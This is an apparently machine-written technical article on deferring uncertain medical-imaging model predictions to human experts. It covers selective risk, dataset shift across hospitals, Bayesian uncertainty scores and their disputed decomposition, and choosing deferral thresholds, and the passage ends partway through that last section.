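# Deferring uncertain model predictions to human experts, and whether the threshold holds on new data

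## What deferral to an expert is, and what can change between sites

Deferral to an expert divides work between a machine-learning model and a person. The model answers the cases where its uncertainty is low, and a human expert's judgement replaces its answer on the rest. The idea dates from the 1950s, and computer scientists call it selective prediction, selective classification or the reject option. Medical papers usually call it referral, which can mislead because doctors also use that word for sending a patient with signs of disease to a specialist. A case is deferred because the model's answer is uncertain, whether or not that answer is disease. Most tests of such rules come from medical imaging, where trained readers already look at the images and a reliable model could spare them some of the work.

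### One image, from camera to answer

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. A screening programme can check for it with a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Here the input is a photograph of a patient's retina, and the classes are "healthy" and "diseased". The classifier returns a probability of disease and an uncertainty score, which should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

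Comparing the probability with the decision threshold, often 0.5, gives the model's answer. That answer stands without review if the uncertainty score is at or below the deferral threshold; otherwise, the photograph goes to an expert. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) depict the process this way in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*.

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) includes one example image with a disease probability of 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.14, and another with a probability of 0.68 and an uncertainty of 0.27. Suppose the programme defers to an expert when uncertainty exceeds 0.20. The model correctly calls the first patient healthy, and nobody reviews the image. It wrongly calls the second patient diseased, but the uncertainty is above the threshold,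 so an expert reviews the image before the error does any harm.

The uncertainty in that example comes from a Bayesian model. An ordinary neural network has one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it gives one probability per image. But many sets of weights fit the same training images about equally well, and they may give different probabilities for an image unlike any of those. A Bayesian model keeps a distribution over weights, in which more plausible sets have higher probability. Running the same photograph through twenty sets drawn from this distribution gives twenty probabilities. Their average serves as the prediction, and the amount they differ can serve as the uncertainty score. Measures of that difference include the standard deviation, which gave the 0.14 and the 0.27 above, and mutual information.

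Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. One method, dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each run. Another, the deep ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting points and treats them as the sample. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, used five networks in this way to decide which thyroid nodules might need a biopsy. Their rule combines the two comparisons. It first sends images with high mutual information, on which the networks disagree, to a radiologist. For the remaining images, a low probability of cancer leads to a suggestion of no biopsy and a high one to a recommendation of biopsy. Images with a probability in between also go to the radiologist, because the networks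 agree that they are ambiguous.

### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions. They work with a confidence score that must exceed a threshold; with an uncertainty score the inequality turns round. Write u(x) for the uncertainty of case x and τ for the deferral threshold. The selection function is

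$$g_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u(x) \le \tau \quad \text{(the model answers)} \\ 0 & \text{if } u(x) > \tau \quad \text{(the expert answers)} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers. For a sample of m cases,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_\tau(x_i), \qquad \text{deferral rate}(\tau) = 1 - \text{coverage}(\tau).$$

Selective risk is the average loss among the accepted cases alone. If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is simply their error rate:

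$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} \ell_i \, g_\tau(x_i)}{\sum_{i} g_\tau(x_i)}.$$

The ten invented cases below stand in order of uncertainty, with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Case | Probability of disease | Model's answer | Truth | Wrong? | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | healthy | healthy | | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | diseased | diseased | | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | healthy | healthy | | 0.03 |
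| 4 | 0.91 | diseased | diseased | | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.12 | healthy | diseased | yes | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.22 | healthy | healthy | | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.74 | diseased | diseased | | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.61 | diseased | healthy | yes | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.38 | healthy | healthy | | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.55 | diseased | healthy | yes | 0.26 |

Without deferral, the model makes three errors in ten cases, a risk of 30%. With a deferral threshold of 0.15, it keeps cases 1 to 7 and defers the other three to the expert. Coverage is then 70%, the deferral rate 30%, and the selective risk one error in seven, or 14%. The expert receives two of the three errors and case 9, which the model had right. The remaining error, case 5, is not deferred because the model showed little uncertainty about it.

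At a stricter threshold of 0.10, case 7 also goes to the expert. The model's answer to that case was correct, so the selective risk rises slightly, to one in six (17%), even though the expert does more work. Case 5 goes to the expert only at a threshold of 0.05, where the model answers four cases in ten, all correctly. Lower coverage usually reduces risk, but only to the extent that the errors are among the most uncertain predictions.

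### Calibration and AUROC

Two other measures, calibration and AUROC, recur in the evidence. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the images to which it assigns an 80% probability of disease do show the disease. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probabilities separate diseased from healthy cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The four diseased and six healthy cases in the table form 24 diseased-healthy pairs. The model orders 20 of these correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83, and the four it gets wrong all involve case 5.

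AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked. Halving every probability in the table leaves it at 0.83 but makes the probabilities poorly calibrated, and the decision threshold of 0.5 no longer detects any disease. This is why, as Sadib and colleagues stress, a model with a high AUROC can still produce probabilities that do not match how often cancer occurs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that common recalibration methods stretch or squeeze a model's scores without changing the ranking much. Recalibration can therefore make the probabilities match observed frequencies again and still leave case 5 at the same rank.

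### What can differ at a new site

Developers train the model and set its threshold on the source data, and users then apply both to the target data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies the possible differences between the two datasets by which step in producing the data has changed. Let Z be the patient's true anatomy, X the image of it, and Y the label.

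**Acquisition shift** is a change in how anatomy becomes an image, P(X | Z). *RadEdit* (2023) lists scanner hardware, scanner software and imaging protocol as the usual causes. These alter resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image. For example, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on images from five British screening services. The system recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine for further tests, compared with 10.9% of those screened on a newer Hologic machine.

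The change need not be visible. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an upgrade of image-processing software changed the sharpness of mammograms so slightly that people could hardly see it, yet an AI system began to recall about four times as many cases. Recalls returned to normal once the investigators had readjusted the threshold. The audit itself covered 498 British mammography systems and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model of machine. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each had different processing settings. Both examples concern a decision threshold. They show that a machine can change a model's output a lot, but not whether it changes the uncertainty score in the same way.

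**Population shift** is a change in the mix of patients being scanned, P(Z). Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained to outline brain tumours on scans of mostly older patients, then used at a clinic with a different spread of ages, where the size and appearance of the brain differ, as does the mix of tumours. Because the label in this task is derived from the image, they regard the change as harmless in principle, provided that the training data covered the kinds of patient the clinic sees. In the broad sense, population shift also includes a change in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Castro and colleagues treat this separately as prevalence shift, which is more likely to cause harm.

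Suppose a certain shadow on a chest X-ray is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. The shadow multiplies them by ten, which gives a probability of 84%. At the NIH, the odds start at 0.012, and the same shadow gives a probability of 11%. A model that has learned the Mount Sinai rate will still report about 84% at the NIH. Its sampled sets of weights have all learned that rate, so their predictions may well be similar, and the uncertainty score can stay low. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023)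 concludes that models need recalibration after such a change, and that a decision rule tuned at the old prevalence may not carry over.

**Annotation shift** is a change in how people assign labels. It alters P(Y | X), so the same image would receive a different label at the new site. Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project in which some centres use a slightly different grading scale, or have trainees do the annotation that senior radiologists do elsewhere. If the graders at a second hospital would call case 6 in the table diseased, the model has made a new error there, but the image, the probability and the uncertainty score are unchanged, so the score cannot reveal the error. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than reconciling the labels or reassigning some of them.

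### Why the changes arrive together

Each hospital has its own machines, patients and staff, so a move from one to another seldom changes only one of these. The three American hospital systems that Zech and colleagues compared differed in both their patients and how their X-rays were labelled. The average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai, 47 at the NIH and 50 at the Indiana network, where 1.0% of X-rays showed pneumonia. Curators in Indiana read the written reports and labelled each X-ray by hand. The NIH used a language-processing program with handwritten rules. At Mount Sinai, the investigators labelled 405 reports themselves and trained another program on them to label the rest.

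Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system from an X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai. Because pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the other, a model could use the hospital to help predict it. Ranking the pooled X-rays from these two systems by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia, but this shortcut is useless at a third hospital.

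The change in the models' outputs matters more for a threshold. AUROC fell moderately, from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai for the NIH pneumonia model, and from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH for the Mount Sinai model. Calibration worsened much more. On a calibration plot, a slope of 1 means that observed frequency rises in step with predicted probability. The slope was 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai and 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH. The models kept some of their ability to rank cases at the new site, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched observed frequencies. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation is that the data cannot show how much of the change came from the machines, the patients or the labels.

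The same changes can happen over time at a single hospital. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold on mammograms from around 2016 and tried it at two of the same screening services about eight years later. By then the machines and the mix of cases had changed, and the human readers were recalling women less often. With the original threshold, the system recalled more than 11% of women at both services, and the investigators had to reset it after about two weeks.

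The public datasets that researchers use to study deferral mix the shifts in much the same way. Band and colleagues train on EyePACS, a large collection of retinal photographs, and test on APTOS, a noisier dataset from India with different patients and equipment. Sadib and colleagues go from a thyroid dataset in which 71.5% of the images show cancer to one with 38.4%, and annotators also marked the nodules differently in the two datasets. A failure on such a pair usually doesn't show which of the differences caused it.

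### A number on the model's own scale

A deferral threshold holds well when source and target data come from the same place. Geifman and El-Yaniv used half of a pool of small photographs to set a threshold that would keep an image classifier's error rate below 1%. On that half, the classifier answered 78.2% of the images with an error rate of 0.79%. On the other half, it answered 78.6% with an error rate of 0.92%. The mathematical guarantee for their method assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

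A new hospital breaks that assumption, and the cases in the table show how. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.15 and a noisier camera adds 0.10 to every uncertainty score. The order of the cases is the same and the model is no less accurate, but it now answers four cases in ten instead of seven, and the expert's workload doubles. If the new images instead halve every score, the highest is 0.13, so the model answers every case and the risk returns to 30%, even though the threshold is still in place.

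Many published tests cannot detect either failure. Band and colleagues, for instance, rank all the test images by uncertainty and defer the most uncertain tenth, then the most uncertain fifth, and so on. This tests the order of the cases, and in effect it sets a new threshold for every dataset. A clinic sees its patients one at a time and has to compare each patient's uncertainty with a threshold chosen beforehand. The model computes that uncertainty from its weights and the images it receives, so an uncertainty of 0.15 at one hospital may not mean the same risk of error as 0.15 at another.

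## How the uncertainty score is computed from a Bayesian model

Each set of weights that a Bayesian model runs on an image is one of its members, whether the members are separate networks or variants of a single one. In theory the prediction averages over every possible set of weights w, given the training data D:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

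In practice, M sampled members approximate the integral, which runs over millions of dimensions. Methods differ in how they obtain these members, and this affects the score more than one might expect.

### Four ways to get several predictions

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing design. Developers normally use dropout only during training and then turn it off. In the Monte Carlo version, they leave it on and treat each run as a member of an ensemble. The runs approximate the distribution over weights, but only roughly, because the designer chooses which layers have dropout and at what rate, and those choices largely determine how much the members can differ. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, cite evidence that dropout tends to give much the same uncertainty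 for all inputs, even those far from the training data, where uncertainty should be higher.

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks that represents the distribution over weights by a handful of points, one per network. The points aren't derived from Bayes' rule, but independently trained networks can differ from one another in more ways than variants of one network can. The drawback is that five members require five full training runs and five times the storage. Most published ensembles have only five to ten members.

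Variational inference goes at the distribution directly. It replaces the true distribution over weights with a simpler one, q, that training can adjust. Usually q gives every weight its own bell curve, independent of the others, so the network learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight where an ordinary network learns one number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big].$$

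The left-hand term rewards weights that predict the training labels well. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for differing from p(w), the distribution assumed before training. Xu and colleagues prefer this method to dropout because the data determine the spread of each weight, and because in some tests the uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They also report that large evaluations have found variational networks overconfident on data from a different source.

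The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move. A steep rise means that the data constrain a weight tightly, so the weight gets a narrow bell curve; a shallow rise gives a wide one. Doing this for a whole network of 25 million weights would take a 25-million-by-25-million matrix, so practitioners usually apply the method only to the last layer and leave the other weights fixed. Even then, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that one standard way of turning the fitted curves into predictions needed about 450 GB of graphics memory on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and had to use another.

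Other methods of this kind replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, which is designed to be less certain far from the training examples, or put several small output layers on one shared network. All of these methods have the weakness that every member uses the same earlier layers. If those layers make a strange image resemble a familiar one, the mistake affects every member.

| Method | What differs between members | Cost of training | Cost per image |
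|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are switched off | one network | one full run per member |
| Deep ensemble | all the weights | one full training per member | one full run per member |
| Variational inference | weights drawn from learned bell curves | one network, two numbers per weight | one full run per member |
| Last-layer Laplace | weights of the last layer | one network and a fit afterwards | one full run, then a small step per member |

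Uncertainty scores from different methods are not interchangeable. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trained a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested both on irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose under both methods, as it should, but the Laplace approximation gave roughly five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble. Nearly all of its increase was in mutual information, while both parts of the uncertainty rose in the ensemble. A deferral threshold tuned for one method would not work for the other, even on the same images.

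### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a prediction p over the possible classes y,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1. With two classes and natural logarithms, it peaks at log 2, about 0.693, when both classes have probability 0.5.

Write p_m for the prediction of member m and p̄ for the average of all M predictions. Predictive entropy is H(p̄). Because p̄ is an average, the p̄ in front of the logarithm can be written out member by member:

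$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y).$$

Now use the identity −log p̄ = −log p_m + log(p_m / p̄) inside the sum:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member's prediction from the average prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the members make the same prediction. In practice, people usually compute it by subtracting the average member entropy from the predictive entropy, which gives the same number.

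Mutual information is a term from information theory for how much one unknown reveals about another. Here the unknowns are the label and the correct set of weights. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives the same quantity as the amount one would expect to learn about the weights by seeing the true label. If some members are sure of disease and others are sure of health, the label will be strong evidence against one group. If every member gives a probability of 0.5, they all predict the label equally well, so seeing it reveals nothing about the weights.

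### Three images and five members

Suppose five members each give a probability of disease for three retinal photographs. The table shows the scores in natural logarithms.

| | Ambiguous image | Disputed image | Unanimous image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98, 0.5 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.135 |
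| Average member entropy | 0.693 | 0.217 | 0.135 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.476 | 0 |
| Variance across members | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| One minus top probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

For the disputed image, the four confident members each have an entropy of 0.098 and the undecided member has 0.693, which gives an average of 0.217. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. The mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, about 0.48. The ambiguous image has the same average prediction and therefore the same predictive entropy, but its mutual information is zero because the members agree.

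With a deferral threshold of 0.10 on mutual information, only the disputed image goes to the expert. The model answers the ambiguous one, although its answer is no better than chance. This can easily happen with real images. A dark speck on a photograph may be a tiny haemorrhage or dust on the lens. If the training set held many such specks and half of them were haemorrhages, every well-trained member will settle near 0.5, and more training data would not change that. A deferral rule should still catch these images, because half of the model's answers on them are wrong. A rule based on mutual information therefore needs a second check on the probability itself, which is why the rule of Sadib and colleagues also sends images with intermediate probabilities to the radiologist.

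The unanimous image is a worse case, because if the patient is healthy, all five members are wrong and the model still answers. Mutual information and variance are zero, and the other two scores are low. No formula applied to these five numbers can detect the error, because five correct members would give the same numbers for a patient with obvious disease.

### Which errors each score catches

In a two-class task, predictive entropy and one minus the top probability rank cases in the same order, since both depend only on how far the average probability is from 0.5, so they defer the same patients at any given deferral rate. With more than two classes, the two scores can rank cases differently. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a lower entropy (0.69) than 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 (1.04), though the top probability is 0.5 in both.

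Both scores flag the ambiguous image and the disputed one, but they can miss disagreement when most members are on the same side. Suppose four members give a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.30. The average is 0.85, the predictive entropy is 0.42 and the mutual information is 0.25. If all five members give 0.80 for a second image, its predictive entropy is 0.50 and its mutual information is zero. Ranking by predictive entropy would send the second image to the expert first, while ranking by mutual information would do the reverse.

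Which order is better depends on calibration. If the average probabilities match observed frequencies, the model will be wrong on 15% of images like the one where a single member disagrees and on 20% of images like the other, so predictive entropy ranks them correctly. If the match is equally good whether the members agree or disagree, one minus the top probability is already the chance of error, and mutual information adds nothing. Mutual information can improve on the simpler scores only where disagreement marks predictions that are wrong more often than their probabilities imply. This might happen with images from an unfamiliar camera, which is the main reason to want the score.

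Variance across members responds to disagreement too, and it has the same blind spot for ambiguous images. For two classes it has an exact split of its own, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) sets out as an alternative to the entropy split:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

For the disputed image this reads 0.250 = 0.066 + 0.184. Expanding the entropy around the average prediction connects the two disagreement scores:

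$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\text{variance across members}}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

The denominator shrinks as the average prediction nears 0 or 1, so mutual information gives more weight to disagreement there. Two members that predict 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.005. Two that predict 0.01 and 0.11 have the same variance but a mutual information of 0.026, about five times as much. In a screening programme, most patients are healthy and most probabilities are close to zero, so the choice of score can change which patients are referred to the expert. Mutual information is arguably the better score here, since an elevenfold difference in estimated risk matters more than the difference between 45% and 55%.

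Mutual information and variance differ more when the model predicts a quantity, such as the size of a tumour. Ensemble members can then predict distributions of different shapes, and *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that mutual information depends on the whole shape, while variance can miss the disagreement.

Confident errors receive low uncertainty on all of these scores, so they may not be referred to an expert. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that many of the healthy eyes their model called diseased in retinal photographs from another country had low entropy.

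### What five members can and cannot show

Mutual information estimated from a small number of members is biased downwards. If half the sets of weights in a distribution predict disease with probability 1 and the other half predict it with probability 0, the true mutual information is 0.693. Five members drawn at random sometimes split four to one or all agree, and their mutual information averages only 0.58. With ten members, the average is 0.64. Because the expected score rises with the number of members even when the distribution stays the same, a threshold set with five members is too low for ten and would defer too many cases.

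Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, correct the score's bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each member left out in turn and estimates the bias from the change. They warn that the correction is only approximate when there are few members. For the disputed image, it raises the mutual information from 0.48 to 0.57, but it does so by raising the predictive entropy to 0.79, which is above the maximum possible for two classes.

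The main result of Christensen and colleagues limits how much mutual information a confident prediction can have. Suppose four members put the probability of disease at 0 and the fifth puts it at 0.10. The average is 0.02, and the predictive entropy is 0.098, of which only 0.033 is mutual information. They prove that, for two classes, no other five predictions with this average could produce more. With ten members, the most would be 0.048. So when the average prediction is very confident, a small ensemble's mutual information has to be smaller than its average member entropy, whatever the image, and the two cannot vary independently.

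Larger networks make more confident predictions, so more cases fall into this corner. Christensen and colleagues trained networks of about 4 million to 41 million weights on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, holding out three of the ten classes in each as unfamiliar inputs. As the networks grew, the share of predictive entropy that was mutual information fell, to about 20% for the largest. Average member entropy was often better than mutual information at picking out the unfamiliar classes, although mutual information is meant to do this. They do not claim that the geometry explains all of these results. Still, a hospital that replaces its model with a larger one should expect the scale of the score to change, even if nothing else does.

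### The dispute over what mutual information measures

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, like the speck on the photograph. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and it is the only kind that more training data will remove. Researchers usually claim that average member entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty.

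*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the argument for this. If one ensemble member were known to be correct, there would be no doubt about the weights, so any entropy left in its prediction would come from the data. Since nobody knows which member is correct, one averages this entropy over all of them. The rest of the predictive entropy is the part that knowing the correct weights would remove, which is also how *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information. This reading is still common in applied work. For instance, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls the variation between dropout runs "a clear indicator of epistemic uncertainty".

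Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the members, not ignorance. A model that has learned nothing gives equal weight to every probability of disease from 0 to 1, so a measure of ignorance should be at its maximum. Mutual information is at 28% of its maximum in this case, and the average member entropy accounts for the other 72% of the predictive entropy. Mutual information reaches its maximum when half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1, but such a model has learned something substantial, which is that the case is clear-cut one way or the other.

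They also object that the score depends on where the members' probabilities lie. If the plausible probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and then shift to 0.45 to 0.85, mutual information rises even though the model is no better or worse informed. Variance stays the same under this shift, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes up variance-based measures in response to their criticism. The complaint about complete ignorance still applies to variance, which is only a third of its maximum when all probabilities are equally plausible.

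Another objection is that the two parts shouldn't be added together. At the start of training, total uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they are measured on the same scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero for the ambiguity in the data, however noisy the data are. Wimmer and colleagues say that the average member entropy is only the model's current estimate of that ambiguity, which will be poor if the model is badly informed.

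Their experiments partly support this. When they trained models on between 1% and 100% of the available images, average member entropy started high and fell as the data grew in three cases out of four, though the images were no less ambiguous. When they shrank images to as little as three pixels by three, accuracy collapsed, but the mutual information of the ensembles stayed low and nearly flat. The usual reading would lead us to expect this second result, because members that have seen plenty of blurred images should agree that they are hard to classify. But a deferral rule based on mutual information would still fail to send most of those errors to an expert.

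Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, take a position between the two. They define reducible uncertainty as the amount by which predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited new data. Mutual information estimates that amount using the model's own predictions of the new data. They tested this estimate on very simple models for which they could calculate everything exactly, trained on between 1 and 1,000 observations. The estimate could be far off with few observations but improved with more.

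Mutual information nevertheless works well in active learning, where the model is used to choose which images people should label next and only a limited number can be labelled. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) gives the standard explanation that predictive entropy wastes labels on inherently ambiguous images, while mutual information avoids them. Bickford Smith and colleagues also found that mutual information worked better than predictive entropy in active learning, even in set-ups where predictive entropy was the better estimate of long-run reducible uncertainty. Their explanation is that active learning adds a few labels at a time, and mutual information is a decent estimate of how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's weights.

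A score's success at choosing training data is therefore weak evidence that it will work for deferral. Labelling an ambiguous image for training is wasteful, but the image may well be one that an expert should see. Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn: "Uncertainty alone is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model". This applies to every score computed from a model alone, so someone has to check the score against real outcomes.

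The dispute is also about whether the two parts differ much in practice on real images. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by average member entropy and again by mutual information, for twelve methods that produce several predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 to 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) argues that a high correlation is therefore consistent with well-calibrated models on such data. Mucsányi and colleagues had estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, using disagreement among human labellers as the true ambiguity, leaving much of the observed correlation to be explained by the formula.

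How a network is trained also seems to affect how closely its epistemic score tracks aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports a correlation of 0.985 between the two for a model that started from a pretrained network, as medical imaging models often do, against 0.312 for one trained from scratch. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty fell to nearly random performance when the labels were ambiguous.

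One possible solution is to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty with separate methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) does this, and reports that the correlation between them falls as the most uncertain cases are removed. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models have learned to distinguish the two. This is weak evidence, however, because removing one end of a range tends to lower a correlation anyway.

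The critics have the stronger argument about the name. Mutual information measures disagreement between members. Ignorance can cause such disagreement, but sometimes the members agree despite it. We can still use mutual information in a deferral rule without settling the philosophical question, provided that the errors do have high scores.

### A comparison on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods for estimating uncertainty, including dropout, deep ensembles and last-layer Laplace. They ran 18 of them on ImageNet, leaving out one that had memory and stability problems. They trained each method from the same pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 passes through the data, and repeated this five times with different random seeds. Methods that produce several predictions can combine them into a single score in many ways, so the comparison covered up to 14 scores per method, including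 predictive entropy and measures of disagreement. The baseline was an ordinary single network, which classified 78.5% of the photographs correctly.

Mucsányi and colleagues measured error detection with an AUROC for correctness, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Most methods scored within 0.014 of the ordinary network. Two methods that predict a distribution over probabilities directly did considerably better, but they were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. The researchers also deferred the most uncertain photographs first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining photographs over all deferral rates. Every method but one scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the ordinary network.

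The exception was a method that measures how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. It was the best at detecting artificially corrupted photographs, but its developers' procedure included training it on corruptions of the same kind and strength, and it was no longer the best on stronger ones. It was nearly useless for finding the network's errors on normal photographs. Detecting strange images and detecting wrong answers are evidently different tasks, so a deferral rule that has to do both may need two scores.

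The comparison makes the elaborate methods look better than they would in a hospital, because each was judged by whichever of its scores performed best. It is therefore more informative about methods than about scores. Even so, some other score was often better than the disagreement scores at spotting corrupted photographs, the task meant for them. When Mucsányi and colleagues restricted the best multi-prediction method to the two parts of the entropy split, it did no better than the ordinary network.

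On ImageNet, the strongest corruption reduced accuracy to below 25% but hardly changed the AUROC for correctness, so the uncertainty scores still separated correct predictions from errors about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, which has a much smaller training set, accuracy and AUROC both fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may explain the difference. They also found that the order of the methods changed substantially between the datasets on nine of thirteen tasks. Few medical datasets are nearly as varied as ImageNet. In the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues, variance and one minus the top probability both ranked errors better than mutual information did, even on images from the original source.

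## How the deferral threshold is chosen

Even with the score that ranks errors best, someone has to decide how uncertain a prediction must be before it goes to an expert. People usually base this threshold on one of four things: how many cases the experts can read, what error rate is tolerable, how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones, or what an error costs compared with a review. These can lead to quite different thresholds, even on the ten invented cases from the first section, where the model gets cases 5, 8 and 10 wrong.

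The table shows the result of setting the threshold at each case's uncertainty in turn. The total penalty is one unit for every review plus five for every error among the accepted cases.

| Deferral threshold | Cases for the expert | Errors among accepted cases | Selective risk | Youden's index | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0.14 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0.29 | 8 |
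| 0.03 | 7 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0.43 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.57 | 6 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.24 | 10 |
| 0.09 | 4 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.38 | 9 |
| 0.12 | 3 | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.52 | 8 |
| 0.17 | 2 | 2 of 8 | 25% | 0.19 | 12 |
| 0.21 | 1 | 2 of 9 | 22% | 0.33 | 11 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0.00 | 15 |

### Capacity and performance targets

The capacity rule needs no labels. The developer computes uncertainty scores for a set of source cases and sets the threshold at the quantile that defers as many cases as the experts have time to read. If they can read two cases in ten, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores, which is 0.17 in this example. The model then answers the other eight cases and gets two of them wrong. The rule controls the workload but not the error rate, which depends on how the scores rank the cases.

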